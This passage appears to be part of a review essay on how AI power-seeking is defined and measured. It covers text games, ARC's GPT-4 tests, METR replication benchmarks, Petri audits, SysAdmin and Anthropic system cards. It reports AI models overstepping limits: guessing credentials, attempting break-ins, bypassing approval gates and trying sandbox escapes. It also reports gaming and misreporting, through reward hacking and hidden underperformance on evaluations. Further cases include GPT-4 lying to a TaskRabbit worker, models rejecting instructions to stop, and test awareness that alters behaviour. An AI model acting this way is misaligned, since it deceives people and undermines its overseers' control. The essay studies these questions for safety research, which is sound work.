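Other researchers use the games without measuring power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduced ethical violations in one game from 30.0 to 8.2 percent while keeping 76 percent of the reward. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety listed MACHIAVELLI in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* as one of six tests in a risk index for leading models, and described it as a test of strategic deception. Mujtaba and colleagues had found that deception and power tended to move in opposite directions in these games.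 A model could therefore score well on deception and badly on power, so readers need to know which one a ranking uses.

*SysAdmin* (2026) reports a newer test of power-seeking, in which models carry out system-administration tasks and another language model judges their actions. The judge found power-seeking in 1.82 percent of tasks. In a check of its judgments, 11 of the 51 cases it had called power-seeking were harmless, and correcting for its errors lowered the rate. This rate cannot be compared with a game score, which measures the total influence a player exercises relative to random play. But when the researchers directed models towards instrumental goals, the test readily detected the effect. By contrast, when Mujtaba and colleagues steered their points-trained agent towards power, its power score went down.

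## Power-seeking as something tested before release

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran before release. A short section on "risky emergent behaviors" lists three abilities that OpenAI found particularly concerning in more powerful models: making and acting on long-term plans, gaining power and resources (which OpenAI labeled "power-seeking"), and behaving more like an agent.

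### The theory behind the GPT-4 test

OpenAI took its reasons for concern from the theoretical literature. It cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that the best plans for most objectives include steps to gain power. It also cited Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar for the claim that power-seeking "is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents". On the size of the danger, it referred readers to Russell's book and Carlsmith's argument about existential risk.

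The claim about reward functions leaves out the theorems' conditions, and none of the three papers proved anything about language models in particular.

OpenAI also wrote that existing models could identify power-seeking as a useful strategy, citing an early 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues on using one language model to find another's faults. The citation may be a mistake, since the questionnaire study that Perez led later that year seems a better fit, and OpenAI cites that study elsewhere in the card when discussing sycophancy.

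### What the outside evaluators did

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 so that it could assess the risk from power-seeking. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass jobs to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this system, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

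The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested GPT-4 on tasks such as making high-level plans, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, tricking a chosen person with a fake message, and getting people to do simple jobs through the hiring website TaskRabbit. In OpenAI's example, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and made up an excuse, and the worker solved the puzzle. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ARC's full report shows that people gave the model a great deal of help with this task.

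ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. The caution was justified because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

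OpenAI cited theory about what agents tend to do when they pursue goals, but ARC tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources when researchers set it up to try. A model that couldn't do this might still take every small advantage within its reach, and a model that could might never gain resources unless told to. The test was still useful because a model that can't rent a server or keep a copy of itself running can't escape human control that way, whatever its goals are.

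### Capability and propensity

Two months later, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper set out this distinction, dividing tests into dangerous capability evaluations, which show what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which examine its tendency to use its capabilities harmfully.

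"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, cyberattacks and political strategy. Another was "self-proliferation", which includes earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems. The paper gave ARC's work on GPT-4 as an example of a test for it. Power-seeking was on a separate list for alignment evaluations, alongside resisting shutdown and pursuing long-term goals that nobody had given the model. The paper therefore classed ARC's test, which OpenAI had described as an assessment of power-seeking, as a test of capability instead of alignment.

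The two kinds of test support different conclusions:

| What the testers do | If the model gains resources | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct it to gain resources (capability) | It can do so, but it might never do so unprompted | It probably can't, provided the testers brought out its full abilities |
| Give it another task, with resources within reach (propensity) | It tends to do so, at least in situations like this one | It may lack the inclination, the skill or a good opportunity, or it may have recognized the test |

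A capability test is most reassuring when the model fails it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong evidence that it would behave as intended.

They expected this evidence to be the hardest to get, because a model must behave well even in situations no tester has thought of. For example, a model might say it does not object to being shut down but still resist when it has a real chance to. They suggested testing many situations, including staged temptations, and studying how behaviour carries over from one to another. They also warned developers not to train models on the tests, because a model could then pass without becoming any safer, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests.

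### From power-seeking to autonomy

ARC's evaluation team, later called METR, turned its test into a more precise standard. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change strategy when something is not working, all without help.

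A model can meet this standard without being able to escape from its developer. METR wanted the standard to be useful even if somebody stole the model, since the thief could supply a copy and train it to do as much as possible. The standard therefore doesn't depend on the model's own tendencies.

By 2024, OpenAI was reporting such tests under the heading "Model autonomy". The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the model completed some steps of the replication tasks but no entire task in 100 trials. Researchers were publishing little on models' tendency to seek power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, assigned only three papers to its category for such tendencies.

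Models' failure on replication tests was reassuring only for a short time. METR's 2023 benchmark used 12 tasks to test separate parts of replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that systems passed a more direct test, which required them to copy themselves to another machine and run there. The experimenters asked the systems to do this, so the result does not show that the systems were inclined to copy themselves. But once a model can copy itself, safety depends more on whether it will try and whether people can stop it.

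### Audits by other models

Power-seeking was named again in October 2025 as one of the behaviours scored by Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, researchers write a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out, including any simulated tools, with the model being tested. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other behaviours. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models.

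SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the power-seeking category as "pursuing actions to gain influence or control". This category is closer to the original idea than ARC's test was, because the auditor can give the model an ordinary job and see whether it seeks influence or control beyond that job. But unlike Carlsmith's definition and the research on power aversion, the description doesn't mention whether anyone intended the model to gain influence or whether the job required it. A judge using only this description could give the same score to a model that takes over an account and one that runs for student council because a user asked it to.

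Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the published categories have changed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported on an audit of about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. None of the published measures is called power-seeking. These are the closest:

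- Self-preservation, which Anthropic defines only as "unprompted self-preservation behavior".
- Unprompted boundary probing, in which the model explores the limits of its permissions or its test environment without a reason connected to the task.
- Approval-gate bypass, in which it takes an action that requires a person's approval without getting it.
- Unsanctioned sandbox-escape attempts, in which it tries to get out of the closed environment where it is supposed to work.

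The judge's scores go up to 10, and lower is better. Anthropic warns that they are mainly useful for comparing models, because the judge scores every session for nearly every behaviour, even unlikely ones, and the averages depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. A low average for self-preservation may mean only that few scenarios threatened the model.

Mythos 5.1 bypassed approval slightly more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, but did slightly less unprompted probing. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model was overeager to finish its tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. That reading is reasonable, but it does not rule out the kind of power-seeking Omohundro described, in which a chess robot resists being switched off because that would stop it from playing chess.

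### Sabotage, autonomy and the training tasks

Anthropic's risk reports, which look at how a model might cause serious harm, also use narrower terms. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) focused on sabotage. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used the headings "high-stakes sabotage risk" and "overly agentic behavior". The risk report on the same model grouped dangers under "autonomy" and included sabotage at other AI companies and in governments.

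Terms like these make power-seeking easier to investigate because they name an action and often a victim. They also split it into behaviors that can occur separately. A model could sabotage a research project without gaining anything, or build up influence over its users without sabotaging anything.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes six ways Claude Mythos Preview might cause harm. One is copying itself to an outside server and paying for its own computing power, which is close to what ARC tested in 2023. Anthropic considered separately whether the model would attempt such things and whether it would succeed. It found no sign of hidden goals that would lead the model to try, and thought that running an independent operation undetected for long was probably near or beyond the limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model's misaligned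 actions as very low, though higher than for its earlier models. In September it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

The April report explicitly scores training tasks for power-seeking. Anthropic was concerned that a task might reward power-seeking and so teach it to the model. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about each reinforcement-learning environment and asked it for a score out of 100. Anthropic told it to consider whether the environment encouraged the model being trained to pursue goals in the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence, or avoiding shutdown, would help that model earn reward.

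No environment scored above 18. Grading repeatedly failed for 0.3 percent of the environments, so people checked those by hand, along with every environment that scored above 5, and found nothing concerning. Screening environments is a sensible precaution because it looks for the cause of power-seeking before the behaviour appears. But the grader was a version of the model whose training was being checked, and it is hard to know how reassuring 18 is without the score of an environment known to reward power-seeking.

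### An experiment with a login screen

A problem in a later model's training shows how an ordinary task can teach a model to seek access that nobody gave it. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a small fraction of the simulated desktop tasks began at a login screen, but the instructions did not include a working username and password. The model could earn reward by getting past the screen anyway.

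Anthropic then tested how widely this behaviour had spread. It gave models tasks in other simulated computers, where this fault had not appeared during training, and again withheld the login details. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess them in every run. In about 20 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking into the system.

This experiment concerns an instrumental goal, since access to the computer was useful to the models only for doing the task. Their behavior arguably meets Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking on a very small scale, since they sought access that the designers had not intended, at least partly because of a fault in what training rewarded. Anthropic discusses the behavior as reward hacking, a form of specification gaming.

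The main criticism is that the result does not show the models reasoned their way to seeking access. Training had rewarded Mythos 5.1 for getting past login screens, so it may have applied a learned habit, just as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level. The test also made the task impossible without the missing details. A model that guesses a password because it has no other way to continue might never look for extra access when its job doesn't require it.

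The rate also depends heavily on which tasks are examined. A separate check of Mythos 5.1's training searched for clear cases in which the model looked for or used credentials it should not have had. It flagged 0.43 percent of episodes across all the training tasks, and none in a set of older tasks that earlier models had also used. The check was stricter than the login test, so the figures are not directly comparable, and neither the 100 percent nor the 0.43 percent is a general rate for the model.

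Anthropic later audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. It removed those environments from future training until it could improve them. The April check had covered a different model and looked for larger ambitions, so it did not necessarily miss these faults. But a small reward for getting past a login screen might not look like power-seeking to a grader looking for attempts to influence the world.

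### When a model knows it is being tested

Propensity tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model able to recognize an evaluation could deliberately behave well until the evaluation ended. Anthropic acknowledges a simpler version of the problem in its September card: flaws in a simulated environment can reveal that it is a test and change what the model does.

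The newest models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that affect an important choice. It found this in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

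cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Suppose a model tries to get around a restriction in 2 percent of audit sessions. If it never does so in the 43 percent of sessions where it treats the situation as a test, all the attempts come from the other 57 percent, and the rate there is about 3.5 percent. That would be a modest correction. But if the tools miss many cases of awareness, the rate outside tests could be much higher, and the audit would not reveal by how much.

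Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's September audit separately measures seriously harmful actions that a model takes after deciding its situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 did better on this measure than Mythos 5. Such actions are still dangerous, because the model could be wrong about which situations are real.

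Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model can fail them deliberately. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it tends to. Even so, it makes a model's failure on a replication test less reassuring than it was for GPT-4.

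## What the measurements kept and left out

An AI agent keeps a charity's accounts. It can read the bank statements and write to the ledger, which is all the access it needs. The charity's manager offers it administrator access to the whole computer system, which would let it create users, change permissions and read everyone's email. Whether accepting the offer counts as seeking power depends on the definition.

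*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Wallach and colleagues in 2025, that helps with such cases. A background concept covers everything that different people mean by a word. Researchers choose one explicit meaning from these, called a systematised concept, and build an instrument, such as a set of questions, to measure it. Power-seeking is a background concept, and different researchers chose different meanings from it. Two instruments can therefore produce opposite results for the charity's agent even if both work properly.

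### One offer, four outcomes

Suppose the story continues in one of four ways:

- The agent accepts the access and never uses it.
- The agent says it would like the access, but declines.
- The charity's auditor asks for a report that only an administrator can run, so the agent accepts.
- The agent has read that the charity will replace it next month, and accepts so that it can block the replacement.

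The table gives each definition's answer to whether the agent sought power.

| Definition | Accepts, never uses it | Wants it, declines | Needs it for the task | Accepts to prevent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking | Depends on the reason | No | No | Yes |
| More power than the task needs | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Questionnaire | No statement to score | Yes | No statement to score | Only if it states its aim |
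| Game score | Little or nothing | Nothing | Depends on what it does next | Depends on what it does next |
| Replication test | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Some evidence of ability, if it succeeds |

POWER depends only on what an agent could do after it acts. If an agent is offered access that adds options and removes none, accepting it counts as seeking more POWER than declining it, whatever the agent's reasons.

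Carlsmith's definition gives no clear answer when the agent accepts the access and then does nothing. The manager offered it, so the agent did not defy anyone. The agent may have accepted out of something like politeness, or because a fault in its objectives makes it collect permissions, and the logs would look the same either way. The "yes" in the last column assumes that the designers did not intend the agent to protect its own position.

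*SysAdmin* also uses the third definition, from the research agendas, in a setting close to the charity's. In one of its tasks, a model has to create an "auditor" account that can only read log files. Gaining rights that the task requires doesn't count as power-seeking, but the model would be power-seeking if it also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights. However, the test's list of warning signs includes gaining privileges "without authorization", and the charity's agent is authorized to have privileges it doesn't need. A judge would therefore flag the agent if the criterion were need, but not if it were permission.

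The choice of definition can affect the measured rates. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthorizationBench, a test built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents acted without authorization in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of the test's runs. In *SysAdmin*, the corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5.6 percent, depending on the model. The tasks also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

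A questionnaire can score an agent only if the agent answers, and even then a mixed reply is hard to score. In *Cortex* (2026), a language model reads a written answer and rates the desire for power it expresses from 1 to 4. If an agent says it wants the access but declines it, the stated desire should raise the rating and the refusal should lower it. The paper calls this a "behavioral" score, although the judging model sees only what the agent wrote.

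### Which parts of the claim survive

The original claim had five parts: the agent pursues goals, it seeks power as a means to them, this holds across many goals, the power-seeking leads to conflict with humans, and it happens on a large scale. In the table below, "left out" means that the definition can apply whether or not that part is true.

| Definition | Goals | Power as a means | Many goals | Conflict | Scale |
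|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Assumed | Assumed | Proved in some environments | Left out | Left out |
| Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking | Required | Required | Assumed in his argument | Partly covered | Separate premise |
| More power than the task needs | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Questionnaire | Left out | Left out | Left out | In some questions | Left out |
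| Game score | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Replication test | Testers supply the goal | Testers supply the plan's purpose | Left out | Partly covered | Partly covered |

Carlsmith's definition keeps the most of the concept of power-seeking, but it has no agreed test. The rule against taking more than a task needs drops all five parts, which makes it easier to apply. An agent breaks this rule if it collects permissions it doesn't need, whether out of habit or as part of a plan.

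Only the theorems address the claim that many different goals lead to power-seeking. The published game experiments trained agents to score points, and the questionnaires mostly did not give models a goal.

Evidence for the separate parts of the claim supports the whole only if it comes from the same kind of system. One model may produce text expressing a desire for power, another may exercise a lot of power in a game, and a third may be able to copy itself to a new server, but the original argument is about a single agent that does all three to reach its goals.

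### Whether the measures agree

Psychologists use two tests to decide whether several measures concern the same construct. Convergent validity is whether the measures agree with each other, as a bathroom scale should agree with a doctor's scale. Discriminant validity is whether a measure differs enough from measures of other things. Weight rises somewhat with height, but a bathroom scale would be a poor one if its readings matched height more closely than they matched the doctor's scale.

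Researchers can apply both tests at once with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used one to compare a new personality questionnaire for language models with an established one for humans. For power-seeking, researchers would give the same models the questionnaire, the text games and the system-administration tasks, along with tests of ability and honesty. The three power-seeking scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the ability and honesty scores.

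None of the power-seeking studies described so far did this, and their published scores cannot be used to do it because they mostly tested different models. Perez and colleagues questioned Anthropic's 2022 models, the games comparison in *Safetywashing* used chat models available by 2024, and *SysAdmin* tested newer ones such as GPT-5.2. POWER could not go into the matrix because it scores positions in an environment rather than models.

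Papers often don't check their measures against others. Bean and colleagues found that 35.2 percent of the benchmark articles they reviewed compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that measure social concepts such as bias or ideology in text. One paper fully checked its measure against an independent measure, 12 did so partly, and four did not.

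Results for other traits give some reason to doubt that the power-seeking measures would agree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete situations and found that models' self-reports often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. But *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports could predict behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, if the questions were specific and the model answered them in the same session as the behavioural test. When models answered the questions in a separate session, their self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy but still predicted honesty about confidence. Power-seeking might follow either pattern, so it needs its own experiment.

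Language models wrote most of Perez and colleagues' questions, labelled the scenes in the text games, and judged the transcripts in *SysAdmin*. The scores could agree only because these models share an idea of what a power-hungry machine looks like, so agreement would not settle whether the scores are accurate. The 25-model study relied mainly on human ratings of behaviour for a similar reason.

Researchers can also disagree about how to classify a behaviour. In *SysAdmin*, a security alert with the correct code sometimes told a model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. The researchers scored this separately as "resistance to goal modification", so Opus 4.6 has a power-seeking rate of only about 1 percent. But their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, and *Assessing the Empirical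 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats resistance to shutdown as a special case of power-seeking.

The separate score is defensible here. Opus 4.6 reasoned that the alert was a trick because it arrived as an ordinary user message. A charity would want its agent to be suspicious of a stranger who knew a password. But a reader who sees only the 1 percent figure would not learn that the model often refused to stop.

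### Power, ability and bad behaviour

Ren and colleagues' paper *Safetywashing* offers a way to check whether a safety score actually measures general ability. They collected many models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single scale along which the models differed most, and gave each model a capability score on that scale. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

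A test of whether models recognise everyday moral principles had a correlation of about 0.82 with general capability, so it adds little information about a model beyond its general ability. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have about the same correlation with each other.

The games' power score had a correlation of −0.46 with capability, so more capable models did not look safer. But this is weak evidence that the games measure something distinct from capability, because a strong negative correlation also means that two scores overlap. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 as low, and this one is larger in absolute value. The games' score for ethical violations had a similar correlation with capability, −0.53, so this comparison does little to separate power from immorality.

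The results from Mujtaba and colleagues make that harder still. These are the averages for ten games, with the random player set at 100:

| Player | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 163.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained for points with an artificial conscience | 106.31 | 105.70 |
| Llama 2 | 100.96 | 103.58 |
| Llama 2 with instructions to be good | 99.35 | 96.98 |

Every player's power and violation scores are within three points of each other. This is probably partly because both are sums, which grow when a player survives longer. The conscience also penalized both. Still, a player's violations predict its power score quite well, so these totals give little reason to think of power as a separate trait.

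A computed measure of power can overlap with ability even more. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated empowerment, the older measure of an agent's control, from records of agents browsing websites. In three of four kinds of website, agents with more empowerment also did better at their tasks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. This result supports the paper's proposal to use empowerment as a measure of general ability, but it also makes it harder to use empowerment to measure power-seeking separately from ability.

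One of Song and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the charity case. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page before it could do its work. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, and its estimated empowerment rose when it entered valid details. The job required the login, so Carlsmith would not call this misaligned power-seeking. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, though they think the measure could help find moments worth checking.

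Confusion can also look like power-seeking. In the same study, one model strayed from a copy of Reddit to the real site in about 40 percent of its attempts, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. In *SysAdmin*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest power-seeking rate, but the researchers attributed some of this to hallucination. The model guessed what upcoming tasks involved from their names on a list and started on them without being asked. Across all models, power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer. Hard tasks may lead models to take more control, or may give them more time to make mistakes that a judge flags as power-seeking.

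Obedience and acting are other possible explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Early researchers were impressed by chimpanzees' signing until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed recordings and found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Similarly, a story about a company that is about to replace its AI may prompt a model to act out the next scene without having the goals it portrays.

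Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions, and suggest one for experiments in which a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down. The experimenter could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers over shutting down, conflicting instructions would explain both results without assuming that it wants to survive. For the charity's agent, the control might be to offer an equally unnecessary subscription to a gardening magazine. If the agent accepts the magazine as readily as the administrator access, it probably tends to accept whatever it is offered.

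### How citations merge the meanings

Mujtaba and colleagues write that earlier research "has shown that misaligned agents can develop power-seeking behavior", and cite four works in support. Only one of these, the paper that introduced the text games, involved agents that learned to take power by acting, and their designers had trained them to earn points in the games. The theorem by Turner and colleagues is about optimal policies, the questionnaire study recorded what language models said, and the fourth work is a survey of the field.

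*SysAdmin* cites the theorem for the idea that sufficiently capable systems will naturally seek power to accomplish "any goal", leaving out the theorem's symmetry conditions and its limit to "most" goals. It also defines power-seeking as going beyond what a task needs, and credits that definition to the paper that introduced the games. But as Mujtaba and colleagues restate it, the games' power score measures influence on the world regardless of need, so a player who has to break down a door to finish the story gets the same score as one who does it for fun.

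Clark is more careful in his 2026 paper, where he calls power-seeking "proven or measured" but only for optimal policies under symmetry, learned goals under certain assumptions, and small gridworlds. He adds that nobody knows whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as having negative value. The gridworld measurements were calculations, so even this limited claim concerns incentives, not observed behaviour. His introduction goes further, describing power-seeking and several related tendencies as measurable, and in some cases emergent, properties of current systems.

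Even critics of loose reasoning pair a broad definition of power-seeking with measurements of something else. Summerfield and colleagues introduce power-seeking with the claim that power is useful for any objective, then say that experimenters often measure it by whether a model escapes human control or beats people by illegitimate means, such as cheating at chess. Cheating at chess may be a bad sign, but it is quite different from gaining resources that would help with any goal.

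Psychologists have names for two ways that labels can mislead. The jangle fallacy, which Ren and colleagues warn of, is the belief that two things differ because they have different names. Treating two things as one because they share a name is usually called the jingle fallacy. *The Proxy Presumption* describes results that seem to build on each other only because they share a label, but it calls this jangle rather than jingle.

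*Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that human terms applied to AI can carry "unproven connotations". "Power-seeking" suggests ambition, which none of the scores establishes. The phrase "accepted access it did not need" would describe the charity's agent without implying a motive.

### Whether the exchange was worth making

Before 2021, researchers could not run an experiment on power-seeking that might prove them wrong. *SysAdmin* found that models seldom take privileges they don't need, but it could have found that they do so in half their tasks. In the text games, a penalty could have failed to reduce the power score or ruined the agents' play. These tests have many faults, but researchers found most of them because others could examine the questions, games and transcripts.

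Measurement also let people work on the problem without first settling the argument about superintelligence. Mujtaba and colleagues work at Kitware, a software company, and the US military helped fund their research. Two of the three researchers who estimated empowerment are in a physics department. Both groups could start from an existing set of games or an existing formula and compare their methods with earlier ones.

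Supporters of partial measures can point out that early instruments are usually crude and improve with use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated 19 studies of dangerous tendencies and abilities in models released up to mid-2025, and judged that none could be confidently applied to real-world use. But it also argues that stronger evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get responsibly, since the most realistic test of whether a model can escape is to let it try. If so, waiting for a fully valid test would mean waiting until an accident happens. The paper concludes that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk is a reason to look for more evidence.

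This is a good reason to keep the tests, but not to report them under one name. When results share a name, readers credit each with the authority of the others. The theorem makes a questionnaire answer look like a sign of something deep, and the answer makes it look as if someone had observed what the theorem describes. Ren and colleagues give a reason to doubt that careful readers will keep the meanings apart. Early robustness researchers used scores that corrected for a model's general ability, but later ones drifted back to scores that did not. Developers have also presented results as evidence of safety after the people who built the tests had warned about their limits.

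Bean and colleagues' general advice for benchmarks is to state exactly what a test covers and what it leaves out, and to measure the components separately. Following it would help here. *SysAdmin* partly does so by scoring self-preservation, resource acquisition and three other categories individually. But it also reports an overall rate, which readers could mistake for the rate at which models refuse to stop.

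If researchers use separate, narrower names for accepting unneeded permissions and resisting replacement, they have to show that the two behaviours are linked. An agent that accepts a permission it will never use is a minor security problem, and people worry about it mainly because the original theory links it to agents that resist replacement. Researchers could begin by running all four versions of the charity's offer on the same set of models and checking whether the models that take access they don't need also use it to avoid being replaced.
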